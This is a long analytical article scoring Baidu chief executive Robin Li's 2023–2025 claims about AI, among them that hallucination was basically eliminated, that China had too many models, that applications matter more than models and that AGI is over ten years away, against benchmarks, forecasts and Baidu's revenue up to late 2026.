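# Robin Li's forecasts about large AI models, 2023–2025, and how they turned out

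## What Robin Li predicted, and how a prediction is scored

Robin Li (Li Yanhong) is the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Baidu, which he started in 2000 and which runs China's dominant search engine. He told TIME in November 2025 that Baidu began investing seriously in artificial intelligence around 2012, when deep learning proved much more precise than older methods at recognising images. By early 2023 many observers thought Baidu had fallen behind Alibaba and Tencent in video, gaming and social media, according to *Baidu's Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Yu, 2023). On 16 March that year, three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Baidu launched a chatbot, Ernie Bot, built on its Ernie models (Wenxin in Chinese). The launch gave Baidu an early lead in China. By February 2025 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were threatening that lead, according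 to *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025).

Li made his four best-known claims about AI in the two years after that launch. He said that China was wasting resources on too many foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that can support many different products (Chinese speakers usually say "large model"). He said that what mattered was the application layer, meaning the products built on the models, and he was most hopeful about agents, which plan steps and use tools to carry out a task. He said that closed models, which outsiders can use only through the maker's service, would outpace open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run. Most people call open-weight models "open source", though their makers rarely release the training data. He also said that hallucination, in which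 models present false or unsupported statements as fact, was basically gone.

His arguments use three technical terms. Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model to produce an answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches relevant documents and the model answers from them. Baidu's iRAG fetches reference pictures instead, to keep wrong details out of generated images. A mixture of experts is a model design that uses only a small share of the parameters for each token, or piece of text. BOCOM International's *2024 百度 Create AI 大会纪要* (2024), a broker's note on a Baidu conference, defines this last term more loosely as switching between large and small models to suit the task.

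### Where he said it

Li regularly speaks at three events. Baidu World, the company's flagship event, is held in autumn, and the 2024 edition opened in Shanghai on 12 November. Baidu Create, which is for developers, is usually held in spring, and in 2024 it took place in Shenzhen on 16 April. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai is not a Baidu event, and Li is one of many speakers there.

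Several of his most quoted lines come from elsewhere. He made the remark about a hundred models at the X-Lake Forum, an industry event in Shenzhen. Deng (2023) reported it in *Chinese tech companies' frenzy over AI large language models*. Some of his bluntest words about open models come from two speeches to Baidu staff that reached the press. Liu (2024) summarised the April speech in *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says*. Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) is an English version of the September speech, from a transcript that Sina Technology obtained. Li also talked about hallucination at a Harvard Business Review conference in October 2024, a month before Baidu World. Liu (2024) reported the WAIC speech in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*, and Xinmin Weekly (2025) printed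 part of the Chinese wording of what he said at Baidu World.

| Date | Claim | Wording | Place | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Too many models | "We need 1 million AI-native applications, but we don't need 100 big models" | X-Lake Forum, Shenzhen | Deng, press report of a public speech |
| 11 April 2024 | Closed ahead of open | The best foundation models in China and the US are all closed (paraphrase) | Speech to Baidu staff | Liu, English summary of a leaked speech |
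| 4 July 2024 | Applications over models | Open and closed models are both useless without applications (paraphrase) | WAIC, Shanghai | Liu, press report of a public speech |
| Published 11 September 2024 | Closed ahead of open | "The difference between different models will not become smaller, it will become larger" | Speech to Baidu staff | Wallstreetcn, translated transcript of a leaked speech |
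| 12 November 2024 | Hallucination | Large models have basically eliminated hallucination (paraphrase) | Baidu World, Shanghai | Public speech; Xinmin Weekly has part of the Chinese |

Li often repeated himself. *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting* (Chen, 2024) reported that he complained again about the "war of a hundred models" at WAIC. He also criticised the efficiency of open models at Baidu Create.

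### What leaks and translations do to the wording

Baidu has not approved the text of a leaked speech, and whoever leaked it may have cut parts. But Li was talking to his employees, so he had less reason to make a sales pitch than he did at a conference. At least one leak from inside Baidu was genuine. It was a line from an internal speech saying that Baidu would not build a rival to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, however popular Sora became. Li repeated that decision in public after Baidu World 2024, as 梦晨 (2024) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

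Translation probably does more damage, especially to numbers. Chinese counts large quantities in units of ten thousand (万) and a hundred million (亿), so translators can easily add or drop a zero. In Wallstreetcn's transcript, Li says Ernie handled over 6 billion calls a day in September 2024, but Huanqiu's Chinese-language report *百度文心大模型技术再升级* (2024) gives Baidu's own figure two months later as 1.5 billion. Li probably said six 亿, or 600 million, which would fit between the 200 million daily calls in BOCOM International's April note and the 1.5 billion in November. Liu's WAIC report makes a similar mistake. It gives Ernie Bot 500 million daily users in July, but Huanqiu put the total number of users at 430 million four months later, so the 500 million were almost certainly calls.

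Translation can also change a forecast's wording. Fortune China's *李彦宏:不断重复开发大模型是极大浪费* (2023) reports on the Shenzhen speech in both Chinese and English. In the Chinese version, Li calls for on the order of one million applications (100万量级) and says that 100 large models are unnecessary. The English version changes one million to "millions" and omits the remark about 100 models. The Chinese also shows that he objected to building foundation models repeatedly (不断地重复开发), not to building them at all.

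Sources differ on what Li predicted in his September speech. *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S* (Sun, 2024) presents the speech as a forecast that Chinese models would fall further behind OpenAI's. In the transcript, Li doubts that new models have narrowed the gap with OpenAI, but he predicts a widening gap between models in general and doesn't compare countries. A Chinese model that overtook the rest of the field would confirm Li's prediction but refute Sun's version of it.

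The hallucination claim has a weak and a strong form. In the English summary of Zhou (2024), in *Baidu told a sexy story*, Li says only that the accuracy of AI had improved significantly over 24 months, which few people would dispute. In Xinmin Weekly, Baidu came closer to the strong form, saying in Chinese that AI had gone from talking nonsense with a straight face (一本正经地胡说八道) to being usable and trustworthy.

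### Forecast, description, advice, sales claim

Li's remarks are of four kinds, and each needs its own test, although headlines tend to call anything a chief executive says about his industry a prediction.

A good forecast has a date. Wang and Yu recorded that by early 2023 Li had predicted that smart traffic systems would end the need for limits on car purchases and driving in China by 2027, and that traffic jams could be basically gone by 2032. His statement about growing differences between models is also a forecast, but it has no deadline.

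The hallucination claim, by contrast, describes models as they were when Li made it, as does his April 2024 remark that the best models were all closed. Each was true or false on the day he said it, so if models stopped hallucinating in 2026, that would not make a claim about 2024 true.

"We don't need 100 big models" is advice, but advice usually rests on a prediction about what will happen to people who ignore it, and we can score that prediction.

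Some of Li's statements were sales claims. In March 2024 he said on state television that Ernie 4 beat OpenAI's GPT-4 at Chinese tasks such as writing *qinyuanchun*, a 114-character verse form. Such a claim may well be correct, but the company selling the model chose the tasks. Che (2024), in *Baidu CEO says its AI model bests OpenAI's GPT-4*, reported that users had criticized Baidu online for its repeated comparisons with OpenAI.

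Each claim is scored on its exact wording, in Chinese where a Chinese text exists, against a written criterion for what observations would make it true or false. A description is judged as of the day of the speech, and a forecast as of the speaker's own deadline, or December 2026 if he gave none. The verdict is right, partly right, wrong, too vague to score, or not yet due. A claim is partly right if it has separable parts that fared differently, and too vague to score if no observation could contradict its wording.

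Li also had a financial interest in all four claims. On an earnings call after Ernie Bot opened to the public, he told investors that only a few foundation models would survive and that Baidu's would be one of them, according to uSMART's *百度-SW(09888.HK)李彥宏:文心大模型日調用量達數千萬次*. Baidu would have benefited from having fewer rivals. It would also have benefited from enthusiasm for applications, because it sells tools for building them and earns revenue when they call its model. Ernie was a closed, commercial product when Li argued for closed models, and he made his claim about hallucination at the event where Baidu presented iRAG. These interests don't make his claims false, but they do mean that Li's word and Baidu's usage figures aren't enough to judge them without outside evidence. His admissions deserve more trust, such as when he told TIME, just after Baidu had announced a new chip of its own,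 that China was probably two or three generations behind the US in AI chips.

### A worked example: general intelligence

On 22 May 2024, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, Li said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would likely take more than ten years to arrive. He said that many people, who expected it in two to five years, had overstated how fast it would come.

Yicai paraphrased the forecast and gave no definition. The closest thing to a definition is a remark from the same conversation that AI "as good as humans" could solve the population problem, because a country like France could then have the productivity of eight billion people.

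On that reading, the forecast fails if, within ten years, AI can do practically all human intellectual work about as well as people do. Li's word "likely" allows some chance of that happening.

The forecast can't be confirmed until its deadline, 22 May 2034, has passed, though it could be proved wrong sooner. Its verdict in December 2026 is therefore "not yet due". The period predicted by the people he was arguing against began in May 2026 and ends in May 2029.

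Eighteen months after Paris, Li had gone from predicting a late date for AGI to doubting the idea itself. "I'm not even convinced that there is so-called AGI," he told TIME, describing it as one model that is better than anyone in every respect. That is a far higher bar than "as good as humans". Applying the new definition to the old forecast would make the forecast much harder to refute, which is why a criterion is fixed early. In the same interview, he said that a year before he could not have imagined how powerful AI would look by then, which is hard to reconcile with confidence about a ten-year horizon.

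Some prominent forecasters have meanwhile moved sharply the other way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) was published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team in the world without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is close to Li's own stricter definition, so if AI reaches it by then, his forecast will be wrong by more than six years even on the terms that favour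 him.

Their update relies heavily on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. The forecasters had used their own model to estimate a less than 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration of that size for November 2026, so their own forecast had also been too slow.

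Forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. Forecasters did better on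 the wider economy, where most had expected little effect on output or employment by now.

Company leaders were the main exception. Todd found them slightly too optimistic: what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Li differs from them on general intelligence, which he thought was ten years or more away, a forecast that puts him with the slow forecasters. He also underestimated the growth of his own product. According to Yicai's *This Round of AI LLM Boom Is Not a Bubble*, he said that a thirtyfold rise in Ernie's daily calls in a year had exceeded his expectations; tenfold would have counted as a success. On hallucination he was much closer to the other chief executives, but he said the problem was already solved rather than soon to be solved, so Todd's allowance for lateness doesn't apply.

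## The claim that hallucinations were basically eliminated

Li made this claim twice within a month, in different words. In mid-October 2024 he told a Harvard Business Review conference that large language models' answers had become far more accurate over the previous 18 to 20 months. He said the hallucination problem had "pretty much been solved" and that anyone using a chatbot built on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) could "basically trust the answer". The Register, a British technology site, reported the remarks, and Slashdot reposted part of that report in *AI 'Bubble' Will Burst 99% of Players, Says Baidu CEO* (2024).

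At Baidu World on 12 November, Li called the change the biggest in the industry in 24 months. The body of Zhou's article, unlike its summary, has him saying that large models had "essentially eliminated hallucinations" (基本消除了幻觉). In GeekPark's account of the speech, reposted by the Chinese trade site 扬帆出海, the phrase applies only to models that generate text, and an image model might still draw Beijing's Temple of Heaven with four tiers instead of three. According to KrASIA's *Baidu is all-in on AI, but Sora-style advances remain premature*, Li also said that multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, had not caught on "because the hallucination issue remains unresolved".

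Baidu (2024) used softer wording in its English press release, saying that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) had "largely resolved" hallucination in text. Li had credited frontier models in general in October, but he credited retrieval in November. As reported in the press, neither speech included an error rate.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

A language model on its own answers from its parameters, which hold a compressed and patchy record of its training text. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step. The operator splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them, often by turning each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When a question arrives, the system converts it into the same form, finds the closest passages, adds the best few to the model's input alongside the question, and instructs the model to answer from them.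 A search company has an advantage because it already runs an enormous index.

Search helps most when the model's memory is the weak point, as with recent events, prices or obscure names. But if someone asks a chatbot about the Temple of Heaven, the top page may be wrong, and the model will probably repeat the mistake. Even if the page is right, the model may give a number that describes the pillars as the number of tiers. If someone asks how many people visited on a particular morning in 1950, there may be no good page. The search still returns the closest passage, and the model then has to detect that it doesn't answer the question and respond that it has no answer.

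Models are bad at saying "I don't know", partly because of how developers test them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) compares most benchmarks to an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so it beats a blank whenever *p* is above zero. If the examiner subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the guess scores *p* − (1 − *p*) on average and beats a blank only when *p* is above 50%.

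OpenAI's blog post about the paper compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The older model scores higher under the usual exam scoring, which counts only right answers.

Baidu's own researchers also worked on problems that retrieval alone does not solve. According to The Digital Speaker's *Baidu's AI Breakthrough*, they built a "self-reasoning" system in which the model checks whether the retrieved documents are relevant, selects the useful ones and reviews its reasoning before it answers.

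Baidu's iRAG applies the same plan to pictures. According to 梦晨, the system searches a library of hundreds of millions of images for those that best match the request, extracts their visual features, and feeds these to the image generator together with the features of the text. The generator then composes a new picture. KrASIA reported that Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, said the model first analyses what the user wants and then, while drawing, handles the key features of the object and the sharpness of the whole image separately.

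One demonstration picture showed a Volkswagen leaping over the Great Wall. The scene was invented, so "no hallucination" here can only mean that the car and the wall look like the real ones. Baidu chose the demonstrations itself, and a few good pictures are little evidence of how often the system gets a landmark wrong.

### Much rarer than in 2023

"Solved" could mean that hallucinations had become much rarer than in 2023, had become rare enough for people to trust answers without checking, or were gone. Li was describing the models of 2024, so tests from 2025 and 2026 are only indirect evidence about his claim. But later models are mostly better, so if they still make many errors, the models of 2024 can hardly have been reliable.

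Early chatbots did hallucinate often. In one early test, researchers asked chatbots for the references behind medical reviews. Of the 139 references from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 55 (39.6%) were made up. The share was 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard, according to figures collected by the fact-checking site Lenz.

Many of the tests from that period have since become too easy for the best models. Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has ranked models by how often they add unsupported claims when summarising a short document. It later replaced the documents with a larger and much harder set, which it said was meant to challenge models such as GPT-5. *HalluHard*, which introduces a newer benchmark of multi-turn conversations, also describes past benchmarks as saturated, meaning that the best models score too well on them for the results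 to be very informative.

Progress also continued after Li spoke. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of hard factual questions that uses the stricter exam scoring, in which a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains and declining to answer loses none. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0, according to the firm's *AA-Omniscience*. When it launched the test in November 2025, the firm reported that frontier models scored only slightly above 0. It found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 by late 2026.

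If "solved" means "much rarer", the verdict is right, at least for leading models. It is less clear how much Ernie itself had improved by November 2024, because Baidu published only a general claim, without figures.

### Rare enough to trust without checking

梦晨 offers a good standard for what "you can basically trust the answer" plainly means. People trust a calculator completely. If they type in the right numbers, they use the result in the next step without checking it. They don't place that trust in a model that may hallucinate, so a person has to stay involved and the work can't be fully automated. 梦晨 described this as the situation of AI applications in November 2024, just after Li's speech.

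Others in China thought so too. The day before Baidu World, Xiao Yanghua, a computer scientist at Fudan University, told a forum on AI in science that only systematic "slow thinking" could provide the accuracy and logic that serious professional work demands. According to Xinmin Weekly, he spoke of this as something everyone was still hoping for.

Ten months later, the University of Hong Kong tested 37 models, including Ernie. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025) gives each model one score for factual hallucination (contradicting real-world facts) and one for faithful hallucination (departing from the instructions or the supplied text). Higher scores are better, and the final score is roughly the average of the two.

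| Model | Factual | Faithful | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 72 | 100 | 86 |
| Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) | 73 | 92 | 83 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (ByteDance) | 57 | 88 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 80 | 67 |
| Ernie X1-Turbo | 47 | 84 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 80 | 65 |

Ernie shared 14th place, scoring 47 out of 100 on facts. The test doesn't measure error rates in daily use, but a model with that score is far from reliable on facts. HKU Business School concluded that models generally followed instructions well but tended to make up facts.

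Even the much better models of late 2026 fall short on hard questions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers on the Artificial Analysis test, 68%, and an overall score of 46. Since the score is right answers minus wrong ones, it must have got about 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher, at 54, and since no model got more than 68% right, it got at most 14% wrong.

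Li could reasonably reply that the Artificial Analysis test measures what a model can recall, whereas the chatbot he was talking about could look things up. The test may therefore be a poor guide to the retrieval-based product Baidu had spent two years developing. If retrieval supplies the facts, Ernie's weak factual score matters less than its score of 84 for sticking to the text.

Vectara's test comes close to isolating that second skill, because the model is given the whole document and only needs to summarise it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how another model, which Vectara trained to detect hallucinations, checks each summary against its source. In a newer version, the judging model is also given examples that people have annotated, because the older detectors made mistakes. According to Lenz, several of the better models on Vectara's leaderboard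 still hallucinated in a little over 5% of their summaries in March 2026.

Answering questions from real web searches is harder. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. The 20% is the figure closest to a hallucination rate, though it includes answers that were merely out of date. The study didn't include Ernie, and news is a hard subject because it changes fast. But these assistants could search the web, which greatly weakens the open-book defence. The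 questions in *HalluHard* are also difficult for the best commercial models, even with web search on, and on some kinds of task the models hallucinate more as the conversation goes on.

A low error rate can also be misleading at Baidu's scale. Ernie was handling 1.5 billion calls a day when Li spoke. An error rate of 1%, assumed here for illustration, would mean 15 million faulty outputs a day. Not every call involves a factual question, and many errors would be harmless, but others would do harm. Baidu said its legal agent, Faxingbao, had answered over 16.6 million questions. At the same assumed rate, more than 166,000 of those answers would have contained bad legal information.

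Errors also add up when an agent works through a task with many steps. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that all 20 go right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one task in five would contain an error. Li expected agents to become the main form of AI application, and "basically" trustworthy answers were not good enough for that.

Baidu's own showcase suggests what "usable" meant in practice. GeekPark's account, reposted by 扬帆出海, lists among the successes a system built with the recruitment site Zhaopin that matched candidates to jobs with an average accuracy of 93%. That may be very useful to a recruiter who reads the results. It also means about 7% were wrong, though a bad match is not necessarily a hallucination.

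Li was probably close to the truth about simple questions that many reliable pages answer. But he didn't limit his claim to those questions in October, and he was speaking to people who would use chatbots for business. Taken as a general claim, it was wrong.

### Gone

Taken literally, Li's claim that text models no longer hallucinated was wrong when he made it, and the word "basically" suggests that he knew this. Within six months, at Baidu Create on 25 April 2025, Li himself said, among other criticisms of DeepSeek, that its high "hallucination rate" made it unreliable for complex applications, according to Chang and Chen (2025), in *Baidu cuts AI costs, takes swipe at DeepSeek's 'slow and expensive' model*. He also compared DeepSeek unfavourably with other Chinese models on this point, according to OODA Loop's *Baidu founder highlights 'shrinking' demand for DeepSeek's text-based AI*.

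The criticism doesn't strictly contradict the earlier speech, because a new model can be worse than the old ones. But Li had told the conference in October that people could trust chatbots built on frontier models, and DeepSeek's were among the strongest in China. Baidu also presented the two models it launched that day, Ernie 4.5 Turbo and X1 Turbo, as an answer to persistent hallucination across the industry, according to TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*. In the Hong Kong test that September, X1 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 tied, with X1 Turbo slightly better at sticking to the text and V3 slightly better on facts. Li may have been referring to DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, rather than V3.

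In the same month, Baidu (2025) launched Ernie X1.1 and listed factuality first among its improvements, up 34.8% on Ernie X1, which had come out in March. The company didn't name the test or give the underlying scores. If factuality is the share of correct answers, X1.1 can't have scored above 100%, so X1 can't have scored above about 74% (100 ÷ 1.348), or about 65% if Baidu meant percentage points. Either way, a model that Baidu released four months after Li's speech failed on at least a quarter of the questions in Baidu's own test.

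## Too many models, too few applications

Li argued that China needed fewer large models and more applications that used them. He told the Shenzhen forum in November 2023 that a large model is a foundation, like an operating system, and that developers need only a limited number of them. Reuters' *Baidu CEO warns China's rush to develop AI models risks wasting resources* gives the fullest account of his concern that industries, companies "and even cities" were buying hardware, stocking up on chips and building computing centres to train their own models from scratch. Citing a third-party report, he said China had released 238 large models by October, up from 79 in June, yet very few applications used them. According to Confino (2023), in *Building AI models is an ‘enormous waste of social resources’*, Li wanted AI to follow the path of smartphones, which became cheap and popular and allowed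 companies such as Uber and Douyin (the Chinese TikTok) to grow large by making apps for them.

According to the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily, he conceded at WAIC in July 2024 that the "war of a hundred models" had made China better at catching up with the world's most advanced models, but said it had also wasted a huge amount of society's resources, especially computing power. By Baidu Create in April 2025, he seemed resigned to the number of models. TechNode (2025) quoted him as saying, "There will be lots of models, but it's the apps that will rule."

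### The waste argument

Li argued that hardly anyone used most of the models and that only a few would survive. He concluded that the computing power used for the rest was wasted.

Li's premise about use is probably right, though he supported it by counting models rather than users. The number of models is also a poor measure of waste, because a registered model may be a light adaptation of someone else's, which costs a tiny fraction as much as training one from scratch. Shanghai alone had registered 137 large models by the time its science commission, 上海市科学技术委员会, reviewed the city's progress in 2025. If many of Li's 238 models were adaptations, developers wasted much less money on them than if they had trained them all from scratch.

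Li told TIME in 2025 that "eventually" only a few foundation models would be left. He gave no date, and the forecast had not come true as of December 2026, though it still may. 01.AI, the start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, gave up training very large models in early 2025 and turned to business products. But Zhipu, one of the start-ups that Chen named at WAIC in 2024, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, as did its rival MiniMax. Headlines on TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li warns of AI bubble risk* (2026) show that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were all still releasing models or opening them to developers in November 2026.

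DeepSeek is the hard case for Li's conclusion. It released its first model, DeepSeek Coder, on 2 November 2023, 13 days before the Shenzhen speech, and its first general language model on 29 November, two weeks after it. By Li's argument, both would have counted as surplus models at the time. Seventeen months later, Baidu was pricing its own models against DeepSeek's. TechNode reported that Ernie 4.5 Turbo cost about 40% as much as DeepSeek's V3, and X1 Turbo 25% as much as R1. Cheaper models help people who build applications, which is what Li wanted. DeepSeek also had enough users that in November 2026 it was limiting chats because it was short of capacity.

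Li could answer that DeepSeek's success doesn't justify the many other attempts. Whether it does depends on how likely each attempt was to succeed and how much it cost. If, for illustration, each developer had an independent 1% chance of producing a model as important as DeepSeek's, ten developers would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one, and a hundred would have about a 63% chance. Funding all hundred is worthwhile if each attempt costs little compared with the value of a success. TIME's interviewer put the cost of DeepSeek's V3 at $6 million. That figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research, staff or chip purchases, but even several times as much would be small next to what the largest American companies were spending.

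The calculation works only if the attempts are real experiments. A city that buys chips to repeat a published method has almost no chance of discovering anything. US export controls also made advanced chips scarce in China, so any chips the city leaves idle are unavailable to a better laboratory. Li's argument is strong against such buyers, who were the ones he described in Shenzhen.

Li never offered a way to tell in advance which models were experiments and which were copies. In Dubai in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's R1 startled the industry, he said that innovation cannot be planned. If he was right, nobody in November 2023 could have known which of the hundred models were unnecessary.

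His later account of Ernie is also hard to reconcile with the comparison to an operating system. He told TIME that no foundation model could be the best at everything, so Baidu trained Ernie 5.0 for the skills its own applications needed, such as search and "digital humans", the computer-generated presenters who sell goods in live streams. That is a sensible reason for Baidu to have its own model, but it applies equally to a hospital group or a carmaker, and it leads to many models, at least where adapting an existing one isn't enough.

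By November 2026 Baidu had built a business around the large number of models. At Baidu World on 12 November, Li said new models had appeared almost daily in the first nine months of the year, sometimes several in a day, according to 新华网's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026). Resellers offered the same model at different prices without taking responsibility for its quality, so buyers didn't know whom to trust. Baidu launched a marketplace, 词元所 (roughly "token exchange"), that checks whether sellers supply the model they advertise, tests the service's performance, and gives each supplier a credit rating. A month after going live, it had more than 100 sources of supply and was handling over 50 million calls a day. Li was right that having so many models has drawbacks, since someone has to sort them, but customers were paying to choose among them.

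Li's claim about waste was partly right, since much of the duplicated training probably was wasteful. His broader conclusion, that models beyond a limited number bring no benefit, was wrong, and he had already abandoned it in his concession at WAIC.

### Advice to people who build models

"Applications matter more than models" can be advice, a claim about who earns the money, or a forecast that applications are about to take off.

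Li's bluntest version of the claim, that a model without applications is worthless, can't be scored because a model that nobody uses creates no value by definition. His practical advice, to stop competing on technology and compete on applications, is more interesting because he gave it to Chinese developers of large language models, according to Liu's report from WAIC.

Spending in China gives the advice some support. In the first half of 2025, customers paid 3.07 billion yuan for solutions built on large models, more than twice the 1.29 billion they paid for access to models as a service, according to figures from the research firm IDC in 环球网's *IDC:大模型市场爆发,百度智能云在AI大模型解决方案市场份额占16.6%*. However, spending on model access was growing much faster, at 421% a year against 122% for solutions.

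At Create 2025, Li himself pointed out the main risk for developers, which is that better models can make existing applications redundant as well as make new ones possible. If a company spends a year building a tool to summarise contracts, the next model may do the job without it. He advised developers to find the right use, pick the right model and learn a little fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). That helps, but the model's maker can still move into the same business.

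Li's advice was partly right. It was right for most companies, because by 2025 they could rent good models cheaply from several suppliers, but wrong for the strongest laboratories. If DeepSeek had followed it in 2023, application developers would have had one fewer cheap model to build on.

### Who earns the money

Li's own description of the industry counts against the claim that applications earn more than models. In November 2025, two years after he had started telling people to focus on applications, he told TIME that the industry was a pyramid in which chips took most of the value, models perhaps a tenth as much, and applications even less. He called this "certainly unhealthy" and said applications had to create much more value to sustain the investment in chips and models.

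Baidu's accounts show the same pattern. The table uses revenue figures for the third quarter of 2026 from 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). The figures for a year earlier are calculated from the growth rates.

| Baidu's AI revenue, billion yuan | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | about 4.2 | 8.2 | +94% |
| AI applications | about 2.6 | 2.6 | flat |
| AI-native marketing (agents, digital humans) | about 2.8 | 2.4 | −15% |
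| Total | about 9.6 | 13.2 | +37% |

The share of Baidu's AI revenue from the two business lines closest to applications fell from about 56% in the third quarter of 2025 to 38% a year later. All the growth in AI revenue came from infrastructure. Within infrastructure, revenue from renting out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run models, rose 191%, according to 凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026). Some customers rent the chips to train models, so Baidu now makes money from the kind of spending that Li called a waste.

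The assessment of Li's claims depends on whether products such as ChatGPT count as applications or as models. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT directly, and OpenAI also sells its models through it. Coding agents from model makers combine the two layers in the same way. If subscriptions to these products count as application revenue, the application layer appears to earn much more than it does in Li's pyramid. But that money goes to companies that own both the model and the product, which weakens his advice to leave model-building to others. If the subscriptions count as model revenue instead, his advice holds up better, but his claim about money looks worse.

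By Li's own accounting, the claim was wrong about who was earning the money up to late 2026. He repeated it on an earnings call in February 2026, saying again that applications were more important than models, according to Wallstreetcn's *Baidu conference call* (2026). He also said that a model's value ultimately has to show up in applications, which is a version of the claim that can't be wrong.

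### The take-off of applications and agents

At Baidu World in November 2024, Li said that AI applications were about to have a "shining moment" and that agents were approaching "an inflection point for explosive growth", according to Yicai. Four months earlier he had expected an ecosystem of more than a million agents. He gave no deadline and did not say what would count as explosive.

He had also changed what counted as a successful application. Deng reported that in Shenzhen Li complained that China had hardly any AI applications the public knew. At WAIC he warned against the "super app trap", the belief that only an app with a billion daily users is a success, and said "super capable" applications mattered more. One of his examples was a tool that cuts the time to book a courier from over three minutes to 19 seconds. Such a tool may be very valuable without becoming famous. But the change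 made his forecast harder to refute, because the absence of a hit no longer counted against it.

The forecast has done well when measured by use. Inside Baidu, the number of agents active on an average day rose from 5,000 to 37,000 in the year to November 2026. The tasks they completed each week rose from 84,000 to more than a million, so the average agent was also completing more tasks. Li said at WAIC in 2024 that AI generated around 30% of Baidu's code. By late 2026, the team behind Baidu's general-purpose agent, 百度搭子, was using the agent to generate 90% of its code, though that figure covers only one enthusiastic team. Baidu's revenue from outside customers' use of tokens on its model platform rose 1,159% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but 凤凰网 doesn't give the starting figure.

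It has done badly when measured by money. Even a promotional article for Baidu on Caixin's website reports that many companies that had bought tokens eagerly were tightening their budgets. The article cites a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their company's operating profit. About a fifth said their company was limiting use because of running costs. In a Deloitte survey from August, only 15% of organisations had several agents working together across departments at scale.

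The same article suggests why gains in personal productivity may not bring matching gains in profit. In Baidu's digital-human department, a new graduate using an agent finished in one day a job that used to take five kinds of specialist at least ten days. Delivery times across the department fell by 28.8%, which is useful but about a third of the reduction in the graduate's example. A company may also have to pay for the agents before it sees any extra revenue.

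Baidu's AI applications didn't take off commercially. They brought in just over 10 billion yuan in 2025, according to StatementDog's *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. That is a little over 2.5 billion a quarter, compared with 2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AI-native marketing, which had grown 262% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, was shrinking a year later. Baidu blamed competition and its decision to put search users' experience ahead of short-term income. Total AI revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 13.2 billion yuan, slightly below the 13.6 billion that DoNews reported for the first quarter. AI's share of Baidu's general business revenue, which the company emphasises, rose to 53% partly because its older businesses shrank by 24% in a year.

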